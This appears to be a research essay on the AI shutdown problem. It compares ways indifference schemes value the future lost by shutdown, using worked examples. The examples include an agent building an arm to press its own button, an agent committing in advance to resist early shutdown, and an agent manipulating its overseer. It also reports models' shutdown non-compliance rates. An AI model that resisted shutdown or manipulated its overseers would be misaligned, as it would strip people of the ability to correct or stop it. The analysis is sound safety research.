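# Interventional versus backtracking counterfactuals when a learned world model is made to imagine shutdown

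## What it means to force a shutdown in an agent's model of the world

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI agent that stops when its overseer decides to stop it, and that neither prevents nor provokes that decision. The overseer is the person or group with the power to shut the agent down. In one family of proposed solutions, called *indifference schemes*, an agent that shuts down receives extra utility equal to the value of the future it gives up, so it has nothing to gain from changing the chance of shutdown.

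An agent built with present methods would have to use a *world model*, a neural network trained to predict what happens next, to simulate the same day without the shutdown and estimate what that future would have been worth. There are two well-developed accounts of how to do this. In the interventional account, the event changes as if by outside intervention, and its causes stay as they were. In the backtracking account, the causes change too, so that the overseer, for instance, never decided to press the button. The choice matters because the agent's reward depends on the imagined world. If the overseer's attitudes affect that reward, the agent may have a reason to try to influence the overseer.

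### The motive to resist, and a payment to cancel it

In the standard model of a goal-directed agent, a utility function scores every way the world might go, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that, for almost any such function, the agent can reach a higher score by continuing to operate, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a formal version of this claim, that whenever continuing has strictly higher expected value than switching off, the optimal agent does not switch off. The agent doesn't need a wish to live to have this incentive. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead", a line repeated in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025).

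The incentive can also point the other way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence a shutdown button. Given six assumptions about preferences and planning, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will press the button itself. Thorstad doubts that arguments of this kind show as much about real systems as their users hope. An agent may have several goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and the argument from self-preservation then needs further premises about how the agent weighs them. This is a reasonable objection to a forecast that advanced agents will fight their operators, but it has less force against a designer who does not know which goals training has produced and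 wants a safeguard that works for any of them.

Current agents mostly do stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded software tasks and developer conversations, and gave seven models a way to check that a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of trials across three settings, though one open-weight model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply in 11.7% of trials in one setting. Of the responses that carried on regardless, 12% to 26%, depending on the setting, put the task ahead of the request. Biyani and colleagues point out that such explanations do not establish a motive. It is also unclear whether language models of this kind maximise anything. Still, the theory would lead us to expect an unfinished task to be the reason for carrying on.

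A switch is enough to shut down a simple machine. According to Soares and colleagues, shutdown becomes difficult when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it or building other agents that have no button. Penalizing these actions doesn't remove the agent's motive to avoid shutdown, so the agent has reason to look for a method that isn't penalized. Soares and colleagues concluded that a good design would never create that motive.

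Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed a way to do that. In the motivating example, someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI counted its own destruction as exactly as good as success, taking control would be wasted effort.

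To get this effect without knowing what the AI values, Armstrong adjusts its utility in the worlds where a chosen event happens. Take all the possible worlds that share one history *h* up to the moment at which the event either happens or does not. If the event happens in world *w*, the new utility *v* of that world is

*v*(*w*) = *u*(*w*) − E[*u* | event, *h*] + E[*u* | no event, *h*]

Here *u* is the original utility, and E is the average over the worlds that fit the description in the brackets, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. Worlds without the event keep their old utility. The last two terms together are the *compensation term*. Suppose that, given *h*, the agent expects a utility of 80 if it keeps running and 5 if it shuts down. The compensation term then adds 75 to every shutdown world, which raises their average from 5 to 80. Both branches now average 80, so the agent gains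 nothing by changing the probability of shutdown.

Armstrong recommended that the event be something like a quantum measurement, which would set off the explosives. This keeps the event's probability constant. It also guards against the agent coming to regard "no event" as impossible, which would leave the last term undefined, as an average over worlds with a total probability of zero. An overseer's decision, by contrast, has reasons behind it that the agent can influence. Soares and colleagues replaced the measurement with a button press by the programmers. They used a *normal utility* for the running agent and a *shutdown utility* that rewards it for shutting down properly. They found that their formula gave the agent a new incentive to cause the press when things went badly.

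Schemes of this sort require counterfactuals in two directions. In any world where the overseer shuts the agent down, the scheme needs the value of the same world without the shutdown, to measure what the agent lost. While the agent runs undisturbed, the scheme needs the value of a shutdown that has not happened and may never happen. One reason is that the compensation term subtracts whatever the agent would score after a shutdown anyway. Another is that the agent may need to prepare for a shutdown. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy construction machinery. Whether the machines halt safely during a shutdown depends on how the agent designed the software beforehand, and the agent has no reason to design for a safe halt unless an imagined shutdown affects its present decisions. The forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*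 examines an objective that contains both directions explicitly: a weighted sum of the normal utility with the button press forced not to happen and the shutdown utility with the press forced to happen.

### World models and latent edits

The averages in Armstrong's formula run over complete possible worlds, which no actual agent can list. A world model is the practical substitute. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines it as a model that takes a current state and an action and predicts the next state. An agent can look ahead by trying out candidate sequences of actions inside the model and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. Researchers in the field call this imagination. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) lists an early model by Ha and Schmidhuber, the Dreamer family and the planning system MuZero as representative examples.

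The "state" in such a system is usually a vector of numbers rather than a picture or a description. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a typical design for an agent that receives images. An encoder network turns the current image into a vector, called the *latent state*. A prediction network takes that vector and an action and outputs a vector for the next moment. Applying the prediction network repeatedly to its own output produces a *rollout*, a simulated future that exists only as a series of vectors. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the vector can leave out visual detail and keep what matters for decisions, which lets planning scale further.

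But the numbers in the vector have no labels. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are good, and information about a door, a button or a person may end up spread over many of the numbers. Someone who wants the model to simulate a shutdown therefore cannot simply find the shutdown entry and change it from 0 to 1. They can instead make a *latent edit*, a direct change to the vector chosen so that the model goes on as if the event had occurred. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) tries this on a recurrent world model, which carries its latent state forward from one step to the next. The paper tests whether a limited edit to an object's velocity can put the model on the intended alternative course and let its own dynamics continue from there.

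Velocity is an easy case because a moving object can plausibly speed up without any change in what people around it think. In realistic training data, however, nearly every shutdown would follow somebody's decision, and that decision would follow something the overseer had noticed. A change to the vector that reliably produces a shutdown in the rollout might also change how the model represents that decision, or it might not. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a precise account of what it means to suppose an event.

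### Four ways to suppose that a rifleman did not fire

The most widely used account is the *structural causal model*, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) follows Pearl's definition. The model has background variables, whose values come from outside it, and explained variables. Each explained variable has one equation, called a causal law, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and of background variables. If no variable is among its own causes, the background values determine all the other values, and a probability distribution over the background values gives a probability to every event in the model. An event's causes are *upstream* of it, and its effects are *downstream*.

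Pearl's stock example is a firing squad. A court decides whether to order an execution. If it does, the captain signals; if the captain signals, riflemen A and B both fire; and if at least one of them fires, the prisoner dies:

Captain := Court

A := Captain

B := Captain

Death := A or B

The court's order is the only background variable. Let its probability be θ.

*Conditioning* on a fact means keeping only the possibilities in which it is true. If someone knows these rules but nothing about what happened that day, and then learns that A did not fire, only one possibility remains. In it there was no order, no signal and no shots, and the prisoner is alive.

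A *do-intervention* sets a variable from outside the model. To force A not to fire, we replace the equation A := Captain with "no shot" and leave the other equations unchanged. We can't infer anything about the captain or the court from A's not firing, because A's behaviour no longer depends on them. The court still gives its order with probability θ, and B fires if it does, so the prisoner dies with probability θ.

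A counterfactual has to start from what actually happened, and neither calculation does. Suppose the court gave the order, both men fired and the prisoner died. What would have happened if A had not fired? Simple conditioning cannot answer this question, because there is no possibility in which A both fired and did not fire.

An *interventional counterfactual* keeps the background facts of the actual case and applies the do-intervention to that case. In the firing-squad example, the court still gave its order and the captain still signalled. A did not shoot, perhaps because the rifle jammed or A disobeyed, but B did, so the prisoner still died.

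A *backtracking counterfactual* keeps all the equations and lets the background facts differ. If A and B always follow the captain, and the captain always follows the court, then A would have held fire only if the court had given no order. B would then have held fire too, and the prisoner would be alive.

*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) gives a case with the same structure that is closer to the shutdown of an AI. One stop signal controls two production lines in a factory, and both lines have stopped. If line A had kept running, would line B have kept running too? Under an intervention on A, the signal is still on, so B stays stopped, whereas under backtracking there was no signal, so B keeps running.

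### The steps of the calculation

Each kind of counterfactual has its own three-step procedure. The interventional one, which is Pearl's, goes as follows.

1. Abduction: use the evidence about what happened to update the probabilities of the background values.
2. Action: replace the equation for the supposed event with a constant.
3. Prediction: run the modified equations forward from the updated background.

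Backtracking needs an extra ingredient. If the laws stay and the event changes, the background has to change, and it can usually do so in more than one way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore introduce a *backtracking conditional*, P_B(*n\** | *n*), which says how likely each alternative set of background values *n\** is, given the actual set *n*. Multiplied by the ordinary probability P(*n*), it yields a distribution over pairs of worlds, one actual and one alternative. The procedure then runs:

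1. Cross-world abduction: keep only the pairs in which the actual world fits the evidence and the alternative world contains the supposed event.
2. Marginalisation: add up the probabilities over the actual worlds, which leaves a distribution over alternative backgrounds.
3. Prediction: run the original equations, with no change, on those backgrounds.

In the firing squad only one alternative background exists, so the backtracking conditional does not affect the result unless it rules that background out. It does affect the result in a small numerical model that von Kügelgen and colleagues work through. Let X := *n*_X, Y := X + *n*_Y and Z := X + Y + *n*_Z, where the *n* terms are background values. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, which fixes the background values at 1, 1 and −1. We then ask what would have happened if Y had been 3.

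Under intervention there is only one answer, in which X stays at 1 and Z becomes 3. Under backtracking, the extra unit must come from upstream of Y. If it comes from Y's own background term, X stays at 1 and Z is again 3. If it comes from X, X becomes 2 and Z becomes 4. An even split gives a Z of 3.5. With a bell-shaped backtracking conditional centred on the actual values, the expected value of Z is 3 + *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the variance of X's background term divided by that of Y's under that conditional. As *r* approaches zero, X is held closer to 1 and the expected value of Z approaches the interventional answer.

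The prediction from backtracking on a shutdown button can depend on the backtracking conditional, so a designer has to specify that conditional to settle what the agent should imagine. Suppose the model allows two reasons why the button might not have been pressed. Either the overseer judged the project safe, or the overseer decided to press and their finger slipped. A conditional that makes slips much more likely than changes of judgement will leave the overseer's decision almost untouched, and its prediction will be close to that of a do-intervention on the button. One that favours changes of judgement will predict an overseer who thinks the project is safe.

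There is no agreed way to choose the backtracking conditional, P_B(*n\** | *n*). Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that it should normally favour backgrounds close to the actual one, but they also consider the extreme option of ignoring what actually happened and setting it equal to P(*n\**). The backtracking answer is then the same as ordinary conditioning on the supposed event. Liu and colleagues look for the distribution of alternative backgrounds with the smallest total displacement from the actual ones, and they present this as a modelling choice that the causal laws do not dictate. Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, reads the conditional as a policy for changing people's circumstances. For example, a company that wants to know how home working affects productivity could subsidise home offices or offer flexible childcare. Different employees might switch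 under each policy, and their changed circumstances might affect their work directly, so each policy has its own conditional and possibly its own answer. An intervention would instead measure the effect of imposing home working while circumstances stay fixed.

Backtracking can also fail to return an answer. If no background could produce the supposed event under the existing laws, there is no alternative world to examine, whereas a do-intervention can always impose the event.

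### Which kind for which question

Most philosophers have interpreted counterfactuals without backtracking, a default that von Kügelgen and colleagues trace to David Lewis's work of 1973 and 1979. In Lewis's account, a "small miracle", a local violation of the laws, brings the event about and leaves earlier history unchanged. Pearl objected to the miracles and replaced them with a change to an equation, but he also left the past unchanged. Several philosophers have since argued for holding the laws constant and letting the initial conditions vary instead. Ordinary people reason both ways. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues review, people were more likely to backtrack when the question directed them to the causes of the supposed event, and most did not backtrack when it asked directly about the effects.

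The philosopher James Woodward says, "The two kinds of counterfactuals are just different, with different truth conditions." Backtracking is right for asking how the past would have had to differ, as in diagnosis, and the interventional reading is right for asking whether one thing causes another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues agree, presenting backtracking as a complement to Pearl's method. Liu and colleagues also base the choice on whether the question concerns an outside manipulation or an alternative history under unchanged mechanisms. Intermediate positions are possible too. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) starts from a framework that permits backtracking and shows that one can forbid it by holding all the background facts fixed, or permit a limited amount by holding only some upstream variables at their actual values.

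This view seems right, but it does not tell the designer of an indifference scheme what to do, because "what was the lost future worth?" can be either an interventional or a backtracking question. It might mean what the agent would have achieved if the overseer had pressed the button and the signal had failed, or if the overseer had seen no reason to press. The overseer is alarmed in the first case and satisfied in the second, and the agent's prospects may differ a good deal as a result. In a causal model written by hand, the designer can choose a reading and state it in the equations, but a latent edit includes no such statement. The same vector encodes the shutdown and the overseer's reasons for it, and the edit may change one or both. It is therefore unclear which kind of counterfactual the edit produces, and what an agent whose reward depends on the result would want.

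## The coin toss and the button-pressing arm

In the indifference scheme of Soares and colleagues, the agent calculates what it loses from a shutdown by conditioning on the button staying unpressed. Their paper gives an example, with a coin and a mechanical arm, in which this conditioning gives the agent a reason to press the button itself. The example is simple enough to work out by hand, both with conditioning and with a different kind of supposition.

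### A compensation term for each action

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, *a*₁. The overseer then presses the shutdown button or leaves it alone, and the agent makes an observation that includes whether it was pressed. Finally, the agent takes a second action, *a*₂. The normal utility, *U*_N, and the shutdown utility, *U*_S, each score the whole sequence.

The simplest way to combine them is to use *U*_N if there is no press and *U*_S if there is one, with a fixed score for shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely if this score is too low, and to make one more likely if it is too high. In the second case, an agent that couldn't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that the overseer would press it. A well-chosen score wouldn't stay right for long either, because an event such as winning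 a lottery would give the agent more to lose from a shutdown.

They therefore add a compensation term, *f*(*a*₁), which depends on the first action:

*U* = *U*_N, if there is no press

*U* = *U*_S + *f*(*a*₁), if there is a press

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*_N | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*_S | press; *a*₁]

This is Armstrong's correction with two utilities instead of one. The semicolon marks the action the agent takes. By the time the button is pressed, *f*(*a*₁) is already fixed, so an agent that observes a press picks whichever *a*₂ is best for the shutdown utility (Theorem 3 of the paper).

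Theorem 4 comes from adding up the two branches. Without a press, the average of *U* is E[*U*_N | no press; *a*₁]. With a press, the shutdown terms cancel and leave the same quantity. So, whatever the probability of a press,

E[*U*; *a*₁] = E[*U*_N | no press; *a*₁]

The agent ranks its first actions by this number alone. Theorem 5 shows that, until it makes its observation, the agent acts exactly like one that cares only about normal utility and believes no press will happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and explain it with a bet. If an agent gets the same fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, just as it would if it thought heads impossible.

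This ranking no longer depends on the shutdown utility, so the agent has no reason to write construction software that halts safely. Suppose safe software lowers normal utility by 1 unit, while unsafe software lowers the expected shutdown utility by 1,000. The unsafe software also raises the compensation term by 1,001, so the agent's total utility is 1 unit higher even if a press occurs. Theorem 6 generalizes this to any gain in normal utility, however small, and any loss of shutdown utility, however large.

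### The arm

Under Theorem 4, the agent won't give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a press. This may not rule out manipulation, because the average in the theorem covers only worlds without a press, and the agent's action can change which worlds those are.

In the example, a fair coin determines the normal utility, which is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If it only watches, the overseer's decision has nothing to do with the coin, so half of the worlds without a press are heads worlds:

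Watch: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads:

Build the arm: (1 × 10) + (0 × 0) = 10

The agent builds the arm, although the coin is as fair as before. On heads, it collects 10 as usual. On tails, the arm presses the button and the agent receives compensation based on the worlds without a press. Those are now all heads worlds, so it receives 10 even though the future it lost was worth 0.

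The agent would give up almost 5 units of normal utility to have the arm. The arm doesn't need to be perfect. If it failed to press on one tails in a hundred, the coin would still be heads in 100 out of 101 worlds without a press, and the score would be 9.9. Soares and colleagues point out that the outcome the agent hopes for can be arbitrarily unlikely. If the arm presses the button unless a lottery ticket wins, buying the ticket scores as well as winning, so the agent has reason to take wild gambles.

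If the agent instead ranks its actions by E[*U*_N | do(no press); *a*₁], the do-intervention keeps the button unpressed whatever the arm does. The coin is upstream of the button, so it remains fair. Watching scores 5, and building the arm scores 5 minus any utility lost by building it. If any utility is lost, the agent prefers to watch.

Besides the do-intervention, the compensation term has to use the toss that actually happened, which makes it an interventional counterfactual. If the do-intervention is the only change, the term averages over a fresh toss, so an agent with the arm receives 10 on heads and a compensation of 5 on tails. Its average is then 7.5, still more than the 5 it gets without the arm. With the actual toss, a coin that landed tails would still have landed tails had the button not been pressed, so the lost future was worth 0 and the compensation is 0. The agent then averages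 5 with or without the arm.

Soares and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which an existing mechanism presses the button on heads. If the agent leaves the mechanism in place, conditioning on no press leaves only tails worlds, and the score is 0. If the agent removes it, the score is 5. Under the do-intervention, the score is 5 either way. So conditioning can give the agent a motive to prevent a shutdown as well as to cause one.

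This seems harmless with a coin, but a person can take the place of either mechanism. An overseer who doesn't fully trust the normal utility might well shut the agent down on seeing it receive what it regards as very good news. If so, the overseer acts as a mechanism that presses the button on heads, and the agent has an incentive to change the overseer so that they no longer react this way. Conversely, an agent that can't reach its own button could commit itself to acting destructively whenever its luck is bad, and rely on the overseer to respond by pressing the button.

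### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to *evidential decision theory*, the view that a person should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. The philosopher David Lewis objected that the theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow illustrates the objection with a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A game show has $10,000 behind one door and either $1,000,000 or nothing behind another. A contestant may open both doors or only the uncertain one. The producers have already put the million in place if their software predicted that the contestant would open only the uncertain door, and the software is right 51% of the time. The expected prize is $510,000 conditional on opening only that door and $500,000 conditional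 on opening both. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends opening one, even though the million is already either there or not, and opening both always yields $10,000 more. In Gallow's analysis, conditioning on an act mixes information about what the act will cause with information about how things already stood. *Causal decision theory*, the main rival view, leaves out the second kind of information.

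The compensation term has a similar flaw involving the button. Once the arm exists, "no press" is evidence that the coin landed heads, and the agent gets credit for that evidence as if pressing the button on tails had prevented the tails. Soares and colleagues suggested that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, and left the details to later work. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes one later version, whose objective uses do-interventions on the shutdown instruction.

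The comparison is limited, because an agent that follows causal decision theory would also build the arm, since the arm causes it to receive 10 on tails. The fault is in how the scheme values the lost future, and changing the agent's decision theory would not change that valuation.

Armstrong and O'Rourke define effective disbelief only for events whose probability the agent can't change, which they call "unriggable". The arm breaks this condition because it changes the probability of a press. But keeping the probability constant is not enough to remove the agent's motive to tamper with the button. Suppose the overseer tosses a second fair coin to decide whether to press, and the agent can rewire the button so that it responds to the first coin instead, with tails causing a press. The probability of a press is one half either way, but rewiring raises the agent's score from 5 to 10. To remove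 the motive, the press would also have to stay independent of whatever the agent values, no matter what the agent did.

### Conditioning and backtracking on the same button

Conditioning, like backtracking, keeps every causal law and revises the causes to fit the supposition. If the arm presses exactly when the coin lands tails, then supposing "no press" implies heads under both methods. But conditioning starts from what the agent expected before the toss, while backtracking starts from what actually happened.

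The difference appears when the press had nothing to do with the coin. The table gives the value of the lost future on two days when the coin landed tails and a press occurred.

| What happened | Conditioning | Backtracking | Interventional counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent watched; the overseer pressed for an unrelated reason | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent built the arm; the arm pressed | 10 | 10 | 0 |

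If the backtracking conditional favours backgrounds close to the actual one, backtracking on the first day changes the overseer's reason and leaves the coin unchanged. On the second day, only the coin could have been different, so it becomes heads. If the scheme used backtracking to set the compensation, the agent would average 5 from watching and 10 from building the arm, so it would have the same motive to build the arm as under conditioning. That motive would shrink if the arm could jam in the model and the backtracking conditional made a jam much more likely than a different toss.

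The numerical model of von Kügelgen and colleagues shows the same difference. Backtracking to Y = 3 gave a Z of 3.5 when the change was split evenly. Conditioning on Y = 3 gives an expected Z of 4.5, because it replaces Z's background term of −1, inferred from the observations, with that term's average of 0.

### Agents that ignore the chance of shutdown

Managing the news can also arise without a compensation term. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives that last the same number of steps before shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent evaluates each action separately for every possible length of life and adds up the results, ignoring how likely each length is given that action. The agent acts as if it were certain that its actions cannot affect when it will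 be shut down.

Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley responds to a similar case that the reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes to the other, and these agents have no preference between a short life and a long one. That seems right as a defence of the agent's consistency, but Thorstad's main complaint is about performance, since an agent that won't act to extend its operation will sometimes do much less than it could.

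The trouble with news comes from the separate evaluations. "Expected utility given a shutdown at step 4" is a conditional average, and the agent can influence which possibilities go into it. Thornley adapts the coin example to show this. An agent earns its user $1 at each of the first two steps. If a coin toss goes badly, it earns nothing at step 3 and shuts down at step 4. If the toss goes well, it has a one-in-five chance of earning $3 and shutting down at step 4, and otherwise shuts down at step 3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the early shutdown if the toss goes well, which raises the chance of continuing past step 3 from one in five to four in five.

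Given a shutdown at step 3, the total is $2 with or without the robot. Given a shutdown at step 4, the average is $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, because a larger share of the runs that end at step 4 now include a lucky toss. So the agent builds the robot. Thornley notes that this can happen under causal decision theory too.

Thornley expects little trouble from this in practice. The agent has to commit before it sees the toss, because afterwards resisting costs something and gains nothing at any given length of life. The commitment usually has a cost too. If the robot costs $1, building it lowers the averages from $2 and $2.50 to $1 and $2.33, so the agent doesn't build it. An agent that ignores its chance of early shutdown also has no reason to spend money on secrecy, so it would probably choose a cheap method that the overseer could notice. If a commitment were both cheap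 and hidden, Thornley thinks it would most likely be a fairly benign one, to shut down immediately on all but the very best news.

Advance commitment is the strongest of these points because it rules out resistance that the agent decides on after hearing the news. The argument from cost depends on the stakes. If the lucky toss paid $30 instead of $3, the $1 robot would raise the average given a shutdown at step 4 from $7 to about $14.33 and lower the other average by only $1, so the agent would build it.

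## An overseer who stops runaway projects: one example under each reading

Soares and colleagues warn that an agent has a reason to change its overseer if the overseer would shut it down on hearing good news. They give no numbers for this case. The invented example below adds numbers to show how much depends on the way a scheme values the lost future.

An agent starts a project that is equally likely to turn out modest or runaway, and the agent can't tell which in advance. A modest project is worth 4 units of normal utility and a runaway one is worth 10. The overseer doesn't fully trust the normal utility, so they stop runaway projects and let modest ones finish. About one day in a thousand, the overseer is in a lenient mood and lets everything run. These days are rare enough to leave out of the averages, but they matter later because they are the only days when an honest agent's runaway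 project isn't stopped.

Before the project starts, the agent can spend 1 unit of utility on talking the overseer out of stopping anything. The structural equations are:

Project := runaway or modest, with probability 0.5 each

Mood := lenient with probability 0.001, otherwise strict

Stop := yes if Project is runaway, Mood is strict and the agent was honest; otherwise no

Normal utility of a finished project := 10 if runaway, 4 if modest, minus 1 if the agent manipulated the overseer

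Project and Mood are the background variables. We set the shutdown utility to 0 for now, so after a stop the agent receives only the compensation term, which is the value the scheme assigns to the lost future.

If the agent manipulates, no stop ever happens and the price doesn't matter:

Manipulate: (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 10) − 1 = 6

If the agent is honest, half of its projects finish and are worth 4, and the overseer stops the other half:

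Be honest: (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × price) = 2 + price/2

So honesty pays better only if the price is above 8.

### Conditioning on no stop

Suppose the scheme sets the price by conditioning. If the agent is honest, nearly every project the overseer doesn't stop is modest, so those projects average 4 (4.006 if we count the lenient days). Honesty is then worth 2 + 2 = 4, and the agent manipulates.

As with the coin, only the average over worlds without a stop counts. Manipulation raises that average from 4 to 6 because it adds the worlds with runaway projects, even though it lowers the payoff by 1 unit in every world.

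The agent would do better still by persuading the overseer to stop modest projects and let runaway ones finish. Every project the overseer let finish would then be worth 10, and so would the compensation for every project the overseer stopped. If the persuasion also reduced the payoff by 1 unit, this plan would be worth 9. Under conditioning, the agent's best plan is therefore to reverse the overseer's policy.

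### An average under do, and a counterfactual from the actual facts

Replacing only the condition "no stop" in the compensation term with do(no stop) raises the value of honesty from 4 to 5.5, which is still less than the 6 that the agent gets from manipulation. Forcing the stop not to happen gives no information about the project, so the average is (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 10) = 7, and honesty is worth 2 + 3.5 = 5.5.

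The repair fails because the overseer doesn't choose projects at random. A payment of 7 is right for the average project, but the agent only receives it for runaway projects, which are worth 10. It loses 3 units each time, or 1.5 units on average, and it can avoid this loss by spending 1 unit on persuasion. When the scheme pays an average under do only after a stop, the value of honesty is

average value of all projects − P(stop) × (average value of stopped projects − average value of all projects)

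Here that is 7 − 0.5 × (10 − 7) = 5.5. The same formula gives 5 − 0.5 × (0 − 5) = 7.5 in the coin example, where the arm stops only futures worth 0. The motive disappears only if the stopped projects are worth the same, on average, as all projects. An overseer who stopped half of the projects at random would meet this condition but wouldn't provide much oversight.

Statisticians make the same distinction when they study a treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) separates the average effect on all units from the average effect on the units that received the treatment, which can differ when the treated units differ from the rest. If a stop is the treatment, the lost value is 7 for projects in general and 10 for the projects that the overseer stopped. An agent needs 10 as compensation.

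An interventional counterfactual gives that number. For abduction, we infer from the stop that the project was runaway and the overseer's mood was strict. For action, we replace the equation for Stop with "no". For prediction, we let the runaway project finish, which is worth 10. Honesty is worth 2 + 5 = 7, and the agent has no reason to manipulate the overseer. It also has no reason to persuade the overseer to stop modest projects instead, because a stopped modest project would bring in exactly the 4 units it was worth. The agent averages 7 under any rule the overseer follows, minus anything it used up in changing the rule.

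Conditioning gives the value of the projects that the overseer let through (4), and the counterfactual gives the value of the projects that the overseer stopped (10). The average under do weights each group by its share of the projects: (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 10) = 7.

These figures also require different evidence. *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (2012) points out that an average under do concerns a single hypothetical world, so an experiment can measure it. A designer could block stops on a random sample of days and average the results. The counterfactual figure involves two worlds, the actual one in which the overseer stopped the project and a hypothetical one in which it finished. One estimation method in *A First Course in Causal Inference* averages the outcomes of untreated units with the same characteristics as the treated ones. Here, those units are the runaway projects that finished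 because the overseer was lenient, about one runaway project in a thousand. A world model that learned only from watching an honest agent would have very few examples from which to learn the number 10.

The difference between an average under do and a counterfactual is easy to miss in the numerical model of von Kügelgen and colleagues. Under do(Y = 3), the average of Z is 3, the same as the counterfactual value given the observed facts (X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2). The two match only because X is 1 above its average in the observed case and Z's background term is 1 below its own, so the offsets cancel. If the observed Z had been 4 instead of 2, the counterfactual value would be 5, while the average under do would still be 3.

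A designer can also apply do-interventions to the agent's whole objective, not just to the compensation. The agent then ranks its first actions by what it would achieve if no project were ever stopped. Honesty scores 7 and manipulation scores 6, so the agent chooses honesty. The forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* analyses objectives of this type, as do Carey and Everitt. This method avoids the error in the partial repair because it counts each kind of project at its own value. It has a separate problem when the overseer fights back after a stop fails.

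### Backtracking, and the threshold of one third

Now suppose the scheme sets the price by backtracking. The overseer stopped a runaway project, and we ask what would have happened without the stop, with every equation left in place. Two small changes to the background would do it. The project could have been modest, or the overseer could have been lenient. Let *w* be the weight on the modest project, and 1 − *w* the weight on the lenient mood. The price is then

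4*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 6*w*

and honesty is worth 2 + (10 − 6*w*)/2 = 7 − 3*w*. This falls below 6 when *w* is greater than 1/3.

| How the scheme values the lost future | Price of a stopped runaway project | Honesty | Manipulation | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on no stop | 4 | 4 | 6 | Manipulation |
| Average under do(no stop), paid only after a stop | 7 | 5.5 | 6 | Manipulation |
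| Interventional counterfactual from the actual facts | 10 | 7 | 6 | Honesty |
| Whole objective under do(no stop) | Not needed | 7 | 6 | Honesty |
| Backtracking with weight *w* on a modest project | 10 − 6*w* | 7 − 3*w* | 6 | Manipulation if *w* > 1/3 |

In this example, backtracking can reproduce every value in the table. It gives the same value as the interventional counterfactual when *w* = 0, as the average under do when *w* = 1/2, and as conditioning when *w* = 1.

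The threshold of 1/3 depends on the stakes and on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating. If persuasion reduced utility by 0.3 instead of 1, the agent would do better by manipulating whenever *w* was above 0.1. If a runaway project were worth 100 instead of 10 and persuasion still reduced utility by 1, honesty would be worth 52 − 48*w* and manipulation 51, so the threshold would fall to 1/48, or about 2%. A small *w* therefore gives little protection when the agent is persuasive or has a lot to gain, and only *w* = 0 removes the motive completely.

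### Where the weight comes from

The backtracking conditional determines *w*, and several reasonable ways of choosing it give very different answers.

If the conditional ignores what actually happened, only the ordinary probabilities count, which are 0.5 for a modest project and 0.001 for a lenient mood. Then *w* is about 0.999, and the agent manipulates.

Keeping the imagined world close to the actual one doesn't necessarily help. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe a rule by Lucas and Kemp, two researchers who modelled how people reason about counterfactuals. Each background fact keeps its actual value with probability *s*, and otherwise we draw it afresh from its ordinary distribution. In the runaway example, this gives

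*w* = 1 / (1 + 0.001(1 + *s*))

Even if *s* is 0.99, *w* is 0.998. Changes to the background are then rare, but supposing "no stop" requires one, and a fresh draw is 500 times more likely to produce a modest project than a lenient mood. A reliable overseer is therefore a problem for this rule, because the more reliable the overseer is, the more completely the rule revises the project instead of the overseer's mood.

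The conditional can also depend only on distance, giving an alternative at distance *d* from the actual background a weight proportional to exp(−*d*). If changing the project and changing the mood count as equally large changes, and we leave out the more distant case where both change, *w* is 1/2 and the agent manipulates. The agent is honest only if the conditional makes the lenient mood more than twice as likely as the modest project. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also suggest multiplying the distance weight by the alternative's ordinary probability. The distance weights would then have to favour the lenient mood by a factor of about 2,000 to make up for its rarity.

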